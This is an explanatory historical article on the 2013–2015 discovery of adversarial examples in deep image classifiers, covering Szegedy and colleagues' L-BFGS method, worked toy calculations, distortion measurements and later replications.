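# The first adversarial examples in deep image classifiers, 2013 to 2015

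## Image classifiers in 2013 and what was expected of them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most early cases are images. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, a program changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then mislabels the altered picture, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that this was possible with the deep networks that had recently become the best image classifiers.

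Adversarial examples drew interest largely because of when they were found. Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that machine learning reached human-level scores on several benchmark tasks in about 2013, and that before then mistakes were the rule, so few researchers cared about another way to cause them. Ian Goodfellow wrote the 2013 paper with six others and says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while working on it. The term then meant an ordinary image with a small change. He now prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, including an odd photograph that nobody has retouched.

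### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel. The list is a vector, x, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Two images are close together in that space when their pixel values differ only slightly.

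The classifier passes the vector through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers coming in by a set of weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score for each class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

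p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and the class with the largest one is the network's label for the image.

Training relies on a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an image whose correct label is known. For softmax classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

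The same calculation can continue one step further back, to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, it gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel value, showing how much the loss changes for a small change in that value. Ordinary training does not use it. Zemel, in *COMS 4995 Lecture 7*, introduces it as a quantity students could have computed all along but never did, and describes it as the model's sensitivity to changes in its input.

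For example, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers might receive an "image" of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). If the weights are (−1, 2, 2) for class A and (1, −1, 1) for class B, the scores are 2.6 and 0.6. Softmax then gives A a probability of 0.88, and if A is correct the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is roughly (0.24, −0.36, −0.12). Brightening the first pixel or darkening either of the others therefore raises the loss, and the second pixel has the most influence.

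### How to measure a small change

The perturbation r is the change to the image, so the altered image is x + r. In the toy case, let r be (0.1, −0.2, −0.2), which follows the signs of the gradient. The altered image is then (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), and the probability of A drops from 0.88 to 0.73. The label stays the same, though the loss more than doubles.

How big was that change? There are several reasonable answers:

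| Measure | Calculation for r = (0.1, −0.2, −0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm: the Euclidean length of r | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) | 0.30 |
| Max norm: the largest change to any one pixel | the larger of 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Distortion: the root-mean-square change per pixel | √(0.09 / 3) | 0.17 |

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion, which is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of n, the number of pixel values. This division allows comparison between images of different sizes. For a 28 by 28 image, n is 784 and its square root is 28, so a distortion of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 norm of 2.8.

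A change can be very small by one measure and large by another. Turning a single black pixel white in a 784-pixel picture gives a max norm of 1, the largest possible, but a distortion of less than 0.04. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a max norm of only 0.1 but an L2 norm of 2.8.

Neither the L2 norm nor the max norm matches human judgement very well. Goodfellow illustrates the problem with L2 using handwritten digits. He looked for the closest pairs of images showing different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair by L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. He then added random noise to a 4, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The noisy image was still plainly a 4, but its L2 distance from the original was 4.8, greater than the distance between the 4 and the 9. The max norm orders these cases sensibly, giving 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 for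 any pair of different digits. Goodfellow takes this as a reason to prefer the max norm for images, though he limits the point to visual recognition.

### The networks and the data

Szegedy and colleagues used three collections of images and several quite different networks. This variety matters for the argument because a fault in one design would have been much less interesting.

The smallest collection was MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Half the digits were written by US census workers and half by high-school students, and by convention 60,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. The team trained fully connected networks on these digits, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. The simplest network had no hidden layers, only ten sets of 784 weights, one set for each digit, followed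 by a softmax. The team made three versions of it, which differed in how strongly training penalized large weights (weight decay). The larger networks had two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units and misclassified about 1.6 percent of the test digits, against 7 percent or more for the versions without hidden layers.

The team built another MNIST classifier from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a hidden layer and so needs no labels. They trained an autoencoder with 400 hidden units, froze the hidden layer, and trained a softmax classifier on its outputs.

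ImageNet is a far harder test. The contest that uses it has 1,000 classes, some of them obscure, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog. Glickman and Protopapas, in *Lecture 21*, put its size at 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and accuracy before deep learning at below 50 percent. AlexNet, built in 2012 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, changed this. Sutskever was later a co-author of the adversarial paper. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears. The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each covering the three colour channels. The last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 62 million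 weights, more than nine tenths of them in the fully connected layers, compared with around 90,000 in a two-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer.

The largest network, which the paper calls QuocNet after Quoc Le of Google, had about a billion parameters. Le's team had trained it without labels on roughly 10 million images from YouTube videos, so it did not assign images to classes. Szegedy and colleagues turned it into a classifier by training a simple car-or-not-car decision on the outputs of its last layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

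The models ranged in size from a linear classifier with under 8,000 weights to a network roughly a hundred thousand times larger. Their training ranged from fully supervised to almost entirely unsupervised.

### The expectation that failed

Researchers in 2013 expected these networks to make some mistakes. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, lists tasks on which deep networks had caught up with people, including recognizing objects and faces, reading addresses, and solving CAPTCHAs (the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). But these results were measured on test sets, whose images come from the same source as the training images. The networks were less reliable on photographs from other sources. Goodfellow gives an example from a few years later, in which a leading vision model tagged a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag only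 as "material". His family were also unsure what the picture showed, but their top guess was an apple.

It is easy to accept that a classifier fails on a picture unlike anything in its training data. A failure on an image almost identical to a training image is much stranger, and the reasons for ruling it out were convincing enough that hardly anyone had spelled them out before Szegedy and colleagues did so to refute them.

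"Intriguing properties of neural networks" began with an argument then current in favour of deep networks, that stacked nonlinear layers let a network generalize far from its training examples. Two views of the same object can be far apart in pixel space. If a white vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a black 28 by 28 image moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels change from white to black and 20 from black to white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3, more than twice the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example. Any useful digit classifier has to give both strokes the same label. A classifier that compared new images with stored ones pixel by pixel would struggle to do this, but deep networks handled this shift and much larger changes of viewpoint.

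Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes a network that correctly classifies distant views of an object will also correctly classify images very close to one it already gets right. Formally, for a training image x there should be some small radius ε such that every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε also gets a high probability for the correct class. They called this a smoothness prior, a prior being an assumption that a method brings to the data. The assumption is usually safe in computer vision, since a change too small to see does not turn a car into something else. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques, have it built in because they label a new input by its similarity to the training examples.

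The condition that a label holds within some radius of an image is almost trivial, because these networks are continuous functions and such a radius always exists around any image classified with a clear margin. (Szegedy and colleagues are speaking loosely when they call the networks' input-output mappings "fairly discontinuous".) People expected the radius to be large enough to include at least every change that a person would fail to notice. No theorem guaranteed this, and test accuracy did not measure it, because test accuracy is an average over images from the same distribution as the training images. Nobody had searched the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the classifier did worst.

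### How the paper came about

Christian Szegedy said he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but left them unpublished for "more than a year, or almost two years" because he was too lazy to write them up. He was speaking to Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, a training-data company that has published highlights of the interview. Wang asked why the paper presented the finding as a curiosity when people now discuss it in terms of safety, and Szegedy called it "a stupid story". He said he and his manager had planned a paper on that topic alone, with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then Wojciech Zaremba, at New York University, proposed a joint paper that would gather odd properties of neural networks from several people. Some of the others dropped out because they thought their material wasn't interesting enough, so the adversarial examples made up most of the paper, which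 kept the old title as a section heading.

This is one man's recollection from years later, but there is some support for the early date. Goodfellow says that his first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. If 2011 is right, AlexNet cannot have been the first network to fail in this way, because it did not exist yet.

The usual account of what Szegedy was trying to do comes from Goodfellow's lectures. In *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of notes on one of them, Chadha (2020) writes that Szegedy wanted to understand how a convolutional network works, so he took a picture of one object and had a program adjust it step by step until the network classified it as another. One would expect features of the second object to appear, but the picture hardly changed, which looked like a bug. A page in Goodfellow's 2016 slides headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'"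 fits this account and suggests that the target was an airplane. The notes are second-hand, so Szegedy's own date for the episode seems more reliable than the 2013 they give. The gist is plausible, and it would mean that the discovery came out of an attempt to interpret the network, with no attacker in mind.

Szegedy, Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan were at Google, Zaremba and Joan Bruna at New York University, Goodfellow at the University of Montreal, and Rob Fergus at both New York University and Facebook. Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of their paper online on 21 December 2013 and revised it three times, the last on 19 February 2014. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Banff, Canada, in April 2014. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks on trained classifiers earlier in 2013. Goodfellow describes this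 as concurrent work.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* was planned as a collection of oddities, which explains the plural in its title and why its first finding has little to do with altered images. That finding was that single units in a network's upper layers are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. The second finding was the one that had been set aside earlier. For every network they tried, Szegedy and colleagues could make very small changes to correctly classified images that caused the network to misclassify them. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them.

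## How the perturbations were computed

Szegedy and colleagues set up the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. It starts from a trained classifier f, an image x with m pixel values, and a label l that differs from the one f gives to x. The unknown is the perturbation r:

minimize ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The task is to find the image closest to x, by L2 norm, that the network labels l. The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel between black and white so that the result is still an image. The paper calls this closest image D(x, l), which can be any one of them if several tie. If l were the label x already has, the answer would be x itself, so l has to be a wrong label.

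The attacker chooses that wrong label in advance. For the AlexNet pictures in the paper, it was always "ostrich". The paper's abstract describes the method as maximizing the network's prediction error, which would only move the image away from its correct label, but the procedure in the body moves it towards the chosen label.

### A case with two pixels

For a linear classifier with two labels, the problem has an exact answer. Suppose the classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 and labels an image "light" if the score is positive and "dark" if it is negative. The image x = (0.6, 0.7) scores 1.8 + 2.8 − 1 = 3.6, so it is light. The images that score exactly 0 lie on a straight line, and the shortest route to a line meets it at right angles. Here that means moving directly against the weights, w = (3, 4). The weight vector has length 5, so every unit of distance in that direction takes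 5 off the score, and the line is 3.6 / 5 = 0.72 away. The perturbation is

r = −(3.6 / 25) × (3, 4) = (−0.432, −0.576)

The altered image (0.168, 0.124) sits on the boundary, and a step a hair longer makes it dark.

The box did not affect that example, but it does affect x = (0.1, 0.9). This image scores 2.9, and the same formula gives r = (−0.348, −0.464), of length 0.58. The first pixel would then be −0.248, which is darker than black. Raising that pixel to 0 afterwards is not enough, because the image (0, 0.436) scores 0.744 and is still classified as light. The shortest valid perturbation sets the first pixel to 0 and darkens the second until 4x₂ = 1, which gives r = (−0.1, −0.65), of length about 0.66. The box makes the perturbation longer and changes its direction, so the search has to apply the limits throughout.

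### Why a network needs a different approach

A deep network has no such formula, because the boundary between two labels is curved and the images labelled l may form many separate regions of unknown shape. The condition f(x + r) = l also does not show which way to move the image, because the label is a whole number that stays the same under almost every tiny change.

In a convex minimization problem, any point with nothing lower nearby is the lowest point overall. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, rebuilt the attack and noted that the problem is non-convex even for a linear model. Their version accepts any wrong label. With three or more labels, the images that keep the correct label fill a region with several flat sides, and the shortest way out through one side may not be the shortest way out overall. Fixing the target label l in advance removes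 this difficulty for a linear model, but not for a network.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with a smoother one:

minimize c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is the one used in training, with l in place of the correct label, so it is small when the network gives the wrong label a high probability. Unlike the predicted label, the loss changes gradually with the pixels and has a gradient that a program can follow. The positive constant c sets the weight given to distance from the original image. In this penalty method, reaching the label l is no longer a strict condition, and failing to reach it adds to the total.

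The paper writes |r| without specifying the norm. The obvious reading is the L2 norm from the original problem, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) restate the method with the squared L2 norm in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The choice has some practical effect because the plain norm has no defined gradient at r = 0 and can hold r at exactly zero when c is large. The squared norm is smooth everywhere, which suits the optimizer better.

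The first two-pixel image shows how c works. Let the probability of "dark" be 1 / (1 + e^s), where s is the score, so that the loss for the label "dark" is ln(1 + e^s). With the plain L2 norm, the best perturbation for each c is as follows:

| c | Length of r | Score of x + r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.60 | light |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.39 | light |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.41 | light |
| 2.4 | 0.74 | −0.08 | dark |
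| 2 | 0.80 | −0.41 | dark |
| 1 | 0.92 | −1.00 | dark |

At c = 5 the distance penalty is so large that the image does not change. At c = 1 the penalty is small, and the optimizer turns both pixels fully black to make the classifier as confident as it can. The label flips at c = 2.5, and as c approaches that value from below, the perturbation shrinks towards the exact answer of 0.72. For the second image, (0.1, 0.9), the label flips at about c = 2.02. The right constant differs between images, so the attack has to search for it each time.

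### L-BFGS and one run of the attack

Szegedy and colleagues computed the perturbations by adjusting the image's pixels with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). They also used L-BFGS to adjust the weights when training their MNIST models.

Simple gradient descent repeatedly takes a short step downhill. An optimizer that also uses the curvature, meaning how the gradient changes from place to place, can adjust how far it moves in each direction. Exact curvature requires one number for every pair of pixel values, or about 615,000 numbers for an MNIST digit. OverFeat, the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, has 146,523 input values and would require about 21 billion. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from its last few steps by comparing how much the pixel values changed with how much the gradient changed. Tabacof and Valle kept the last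 15 comparisons, which for OverFeat comes to about 4.4 million numbers.

The method also suits neural-network software well. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) point out in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* that it needs only gradients, which such software computes efficiently, and that moving an image back inside the box is easy.

The 2013 paper describes its procedure in a couple of sentences and gives no starting value for c and no limit on the number of steps. Tabacof and Valle published theirs as an explicit algorithm. A run modelled on it, restated for a constant that multiplies |r|, goes like this:

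1. Hold the network's weights fixed. Choose the image x, the wrong label l and a large starting value of c, and set r to zero.
2. Pass x + r through the network, read off the probability of l, and compute c|r| plus the loss.
3. Use backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation that supplies gradients in training, to carry the gradient of the loss back to the pixels. Add the gradient of the size term, which pulls the image back towards x.
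4. Let L-BFGS combine this gradient with its curvature estimate into a direction, and try out step lengths along it. Each trial takes another pass through the network.
5. Stop any pixel at 0 or 1 if the step would carry it further.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total stops falling, or for at most 150 rounds.
7. Check the label of x + r. If it is not l, lower c and try again.
8. After the first success, test a value of c between the last failure and the last success, starting from the r already found. Keep narrowing the gap until it is negligible, then return the r from the last success.

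Step 8 is a bisection search. It starts from an earlier r to save time, because neighbouring values of c tend to have similar answers.

### The smallest c or the largest?

The shortest perturbation comes from the largest c whose solution still has the label l. The 2013 paper says to search for "the minimum c > 0", which is backwards if taken literally. In the two-pixel table, every positive c below 2.5 succeeds, so there is no smallest successful value, and small values give the all-black image.

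The same holds for any network. Let r₁ be the best perturbation for c₁, and r₂ the best one for a larger constant c₂. Since each is the best for its own constant,

c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂

c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the loss terms gives (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so a larger constant never gives a longer perturbation.

This is almost certainly an error in the text and not in the experiments, since code that pushed c towards zero would be very unlikely to produce changes too small to see. "Minimum" would be correct if c multiplied the loss, so the wording may be left over from a draft that used c that way. The same passage also wrongly gives D(x, f(x)) as f(x), which is a label. The correct value is the image x.

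Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by the constant and look for the lowest value that works, as Carlini and Wagner do in their own attack. Tabacof and Valle call their formulation essentially the same as the original. When Carlini and Wagner describe the 2013 method, they multiply the distance by c instead, and they don't specify whether to look for a high or low value, only that it should yield the closest adversarial example. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also describes a bisection search for the best perturbation. Bassett and colleagues multiply the distance by the constant and correctly state that large values keep the altered image close to the original.

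Some surveys describe the method less carefully. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) repeats the "minimum c" unchanged. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) multiplies the size of r by c, then has the search raise c until an attempt succeeds. In the two-pixel case, a search that started at 5 and went up would never change the image, and one that started at 1 would stop immediately with the all-black image. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) replaces the L2 norm with the max norm and calls the substitute problem convex, which is true for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. Code or Tabacof and Valle's algorithm is a more reliable basis for reproducing the method.

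Two software libraries include versions of the attack. CleverHans, a collection of attacks for testing models, uses a binary search over the constant and defaults to 5 search steps and up to 1,000 optimizer iterations. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* cites Tabacof and Valle and defaults to 30 search steps and 150 iterations.

### What the method leaves uncertain, and what it costs

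A successful run proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can put the altered image through the network and check the label, but it does not rule out a closer one. Szegedy and colleagues say that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses and is only approximate for neural networks. But for convex losses, the method finds the exact answer when there are two labels, because the label flips at one fixed value of the loss. With more labels, whether the target label l has the highest probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others, so a small error can remain even in a linear model.

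With a neural network, the larger risk is that L-BFGS settles in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but worse than some point elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner reduced this risk in their attack by starting from several random points near the original image, but this does not guarantee finding the true minimum. Any distance such an attack finds is therefore an upper limit on the smallest possible distance, and a failed run does not show that the image is safe.

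There is evidence that the early distances were too long. Carlini and Wagner report that in every comparison on ordinary networks, their attacks needed less distortion than earlier ones. They also say that DeepFool, another later attack, finds adversarial examples closer to the original image than L-BFGS does. DeepFool treats the network as linear, takes the kind of step worked out above for two pixels, and repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes.

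Part of the excess may come from the loss. Carlini and Wagner tried seven ways of measuring how close an MNIST image was to getting the wrong label, and they call cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the worst performer. But in their table it succeeded on every image, while three of the alternatives often failed. Its perturbations were 18 to 34 percent longer than those from the measure they chose. They used a different optimizer, so these percentages do not carry over directly to the 2013 results, but they suggest that the original method found perturbations of roughly the right size, though not the smallest possible.

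The box constraint also lets the optimizer treat each pixel as a continuous quantity, while an ordinary image file stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding the pixels can move an image that lies just over the decision boundary back to the other side. Carlini and Wagner say that earlier work largely ignored this problem. It matters most for the smallest perturbations, where one step of 1/255 is a noticeable share of the change.

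The attack was slow because it nests one search inside another. With MindSpore's default settings, searching for one wrong label can take 30 × 150 = 4,500 optimizer iterations per image, each with at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. Finding the closest image with any wrong label would take 999 such searches on ImageNet, which Tabacof and Valle ruled out as too computationally demanding. The later fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation.

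Much of this procedure was optional. Carlini and Wagner's later attack was more elaborate, trying 20 values of c and running 10,000 steps for each. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) judges that attack too complicated. He writes that each refinement gained something like 5 percent and that plain gradient descent would have worked well enough. His remarks concern his own attack, but they suggest that the 2013 discovery probably did not depend on L-BFGS in particular.

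### The comparison with hard-negative mining

Szegedy and colleagues compared this procedure with hard-negative mining, a training technique from computer vision, and did not present it as an attack. The name comes from object detection, where a hard negative is typically a patch of background that a detector mistakes for the object. The paper describes the technique more broadly, as finding training examples that should get a high probability but get a low one from the model, changing the training set to emphasize them, and training again.

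The optimization starts from an image the network classifies correctly and moves to a nearby one it misclassifies. It can therefore construct new images that the network gets wrong, while mining can only find mistakes among images already collected. The correct label for the new image is the original image's label, so nobody has to label it.

Szegedy and colleagues also contrasted their method with the random deformations used on training images for the best vision models of the time. They considered these deformations inefficient because the altered versions of one image are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the model has learned. Random sampling around an image is also a poor way to find adversarial examples. In a linear model with 784 pixels, a perturbation in a random direction typically changes the score only about 1/28 as much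 as one of the same length directly opposite the weight vector. The optimization uses the current model to find the direction, so it can produce new examples as the model changes. Szegedy and colleagues proposed training the model on these examples.

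## What happened to the attacked networks

The search worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, for every network they attacked. The important result is the size of the perturbations, because anyone allowed unlimited changes can defeat any classifier by replacing the picture with a different one. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, call adversarial examples unavoidable by definition, in simple models as well as deep ones, and ask how much noise it takes to produce one.

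### AlexNet and the car detector

AlexNet classified every altered photograph that the team printed as "ostrich", the label they had chosen. They had picked the photographs at random and stressed that they had not selected the best results. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or about 1.7 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. The team had to magnify the changes tenfold to show readers what they looked like.

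The evidence on QuocNet is weaker. The car detector built on top of it recognized a random selection of car pictures but failed to recognize them after small alterations. Szegedy and colleagues printed the pictures and the magnified differences but did not report an average distortion or a success rate. They showed only cases where the detector missed a car, not cases where it mistook another object for one. Still, QuocNet had learned its features without labels, so the weakness does not depend on training the whole network with labels.

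### Six classifiers of handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues made the systematic measurements on MNIST. They attacked six classifiers, starting from training images, and recorded the average distortion at which accuracy on those images fell to 0 percent. The table converts each distortion into grey levels and an L2 norm, and includes AlexNet for comparison.

| Network | Test error | Distortion | Grey levels (of 255) | L2 norm |
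|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 | 1.7 |
| No hidden layers, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 26 | 2.8 |
| No hidden layers, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 36 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 hidden units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 | 2.4 |
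| AlexNet, on photographs | not comparable | 0.0065 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The networks with two hidden layers made less than a quarter as many test errors as the weakly penalized linear classifier, but the attack needed changes of about the same size for both. The extra layers had not moved the decision boundaries much further from the images.

### Comparing digits with photographs

AlexNet looks far more fragile than any of the digit classifiers when measured by distortion. The perturbations used against it were about a ninth the size of those used against the network with 100 units per layer. Bell (2024) repeated the attack in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, found a similar gap, and concluded from it that ImageNet networks are vulnerable to much more subtle attacks. Tabacof and Valle also judged the MNIST classifiers more robust.

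The two networks are much closer when compared by L2 norm, and their order is reversed. The L2 norm is the distortion times the square root of the number of values in the image, which is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 784 for a digit. This gives about 2.5 for AlexNet and 1.6 for the digit network. The total change to the photograph was larger, but it was spread over 192 times as many values.

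Distortion is a better guide than the L2 norm to what a viewer might notice. Doubling a picture's width and height doubles the L2 norm of a change to it, but the change looks the same and has the same distortion. The L2 norm is still useful because it is what the attack tried to minimize, and it measures the distance between the original image and the misclassified one.

This comparison assumes that Szegedy and colleagues used one definition of distortion throughout. They gave the formula with the MNIST experiments, where each pixel has one value. If they divided by the number of pixels for AlexNet, rather than the number of colour values, the L2 norm would be about 1.5, slightly below the MNIST figure. They are much less likely to have used a different pixel scale, because a distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 255 would still be invisible after tenfold magnification, and the magnified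 differences in the paper are easy to see.

Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean of the squared changes, with no square root. Taken literally, their value of 0.084 for a network with two layers of 100 units would mean a root-mean-square change of 0.29, or 74 grey levels. That is hard to reconcile with their description of such distortions as often imperceptible. Their numbers fit everyone else's if they took the square root but left it out of the text.

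### How visible the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues call the perturbation "imperceptible" in the abstract that accompanies the paper online and "hardly perceptible" in the abstract of the final PDF. They reported no test with human viewers to support either phrase. Shalizi (2014) suggested such a test, using people recruited online through Mechanical Turk, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University.

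Both phrases seem fair for the AlexNet photographs, because a change of one or two grey levels is hard to see in a busy picture. But the average change can be small even when a few pixels change a lot, and Tabacof and Valle found that the perturbations were uneven in this way. They computed the excess kurtosis, a statistic that is 0 for normally distributed values and grows when rare, extreme values account for more of the variation. It was 6.5 for OverFeat, their ImageNet network, and 17.6 for a convolutional network on MNIST, so some pixels changed by several times the average.

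A person can see the changes to the MNIST digits but still reads the original digit, so "imperceptible" does not describe them well. A change of fifteen grey levels can show up as grey specks on a plain black background. Tabacof and Valle noted that their distortions were larger and more visible for MNIST than for photographs. They could also make out a faint pattern in the MNIST distortions, as if the attack were erasing one digit and writing another.

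Even that claim is weaker for the classifiers with medium and strong weight decay. With medium weight decay, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 2.8, about the distance between the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in the same collection. With strong weight decay, it was 3.9. A change of that length could turn some real digits into others if it pointed in the right direction.

### What weight decay did

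As the penalty on large weights increased across the three classifiers without hidden layers, the distortion needed for the attack rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, and test error on ordinary digits rose from 7.4 to 9.4 to 20 percent. Szegedy and colleagues made the last penalty extreme to find out whether the attack would still work. It did, although it needed changes more than twice as large as with the weakest penalty.

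Weight decay must have changed the weights relative to one another, because their smaller size cannot be the explanation on its own. Smaller weights make the scores less sensitive to each pixel, but halving every weight and offset in a linear classifier also halves every score. The highest score is still the highest, so no image changes its label and the closest adversarial example stays the same.

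If the penalty is very strong and all digits are equally common, the weights for each digit become proportional to the average image of that digit minus the average of all images. The classifier then compares each input with ten blurred templates. It misreads a lot of real handwriting, but it may be harder to fool, because an attacker probably has to alter a good part of a 3 before the image matches the template for an 8 better than the template for a 3.

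The other rows of the table show no fixed trade-off between accuracy and distortion. The autoencoder-based classifier needed larger changes than the weakly penalized linear one and made about a quarter as many test errors. Gu and Rigazio later penalized the sensitivity of each layer to its input. In their network with 200 units per layer, this raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.102 and the test error from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. They describe the method as having no significant performance penalty, which is too favorable because the network made about a quarter more errors.

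### The comparison with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the digit classifiers coped badly with any change of 15 grey levels by adding Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a distortion of about 0.1, which is at least as large as the adversarial distortion for five of the six classifiers. The two networks with two hidden layers made no errors at this level, and the autoencoder-based classifier misread 0.8 percent of the digits. When the team tripled the noise to 0.3, these three still misread no more than 5 percent. The linear classifiers did worse, with errors of 11 to 23 percent, but they had also done worse on clean digits.

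In the most striking version of this control, the team added noise to images of digits with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. A person can hardly read these digits, yet accuracy was 51 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The team printed them beside adversarial digits with a distortion of 0.063, on which accuracy was 0 percent. If the team clipped the noisy pixels at black and white, the noise changed a black or white pixel by about 0.5 (root mean square), which is still eight times the adversarial distortion.

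Shalizi records the noise in that picture as 0.1, but the value in the caption is 1. The caption is more likely to be right, because at 0.1 none of the six classifiers misread more than 18.3 percent of the digits, which does not fit an accuracy of 51 percent. Noise that weak also leaves a digit perfectly readable.

Tabacof and Valle got the same result with their own networks. They added noise to unaltered images, with up to 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation, and the labels rarely changed. The direction of an adversarial change matters much more than its size, and the first explanations of adversarial examples were attempts to account for this.

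### Gaps in the evidence and later measurements

Szegedy and colleagues had no results for a convolutional network on MNIST. Their AlexNet experiments, which they called qualitative, suggested to them that convolutional networks would behave similarly. They reported no repeated runs or error bars, and some of their percentages probably come from small samples. For example, the strongly penalized linear classifier misclassified 21.2 percent of its clean training images but only 18.3 percent of the images with mild noise, and the noise is unlikely to have improved its accuracy.

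Gu and Rigazio supplied the missing result for convolutional networks within a year. Their network had two convolutional layers and an ordinary test error of 0.9 percent, and the attack made it misclassify every image at an average distortion of 0.095. To save time, they used a single constant c for each network, chosen so that at least 99 percent of the attacks succeeded. This makes the average perturbation larger, because a constant low enough for the hardest images is lower than the others need.

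Tabacof and Valle started from test images that their networks had never seen, 125 attacks for each network, so the effect was not limited to training images. The standard deviations of their perturbations were 18.3 grey levels for a linear classifier, 23.0 for a convolutional MNIST network and 1.9 for OverFeat. (They also list mean values, such as 118.4 for OverFeat, which cannot be average changes, because a shift of that size would ruin the picture. These means probably crept in when they converted standardized pixels back to grey levels.)

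Bell ran the attack 900 times on a digit network with two layers of 200 units and 112 times on VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014. *Persistent Classification* (2024) gives a value for the network with 100 units per layer, but it is also a chapter of Bell's thesis, so it is not an independent check.

| Network | Original distortion | Later distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 0.062 | 0.072 (Tabacof and Valle) |
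| Two layers of 100 units, MNIST | 0.058 | 0.084 (Gu and Rigazio), 0.086 (*Persistent Classification*) |
| Two layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.065 | 0.087 (Gu and Rigazio), 0.089 (Bell) |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 0.086 | 0.098 (Gu and Rigazio) |
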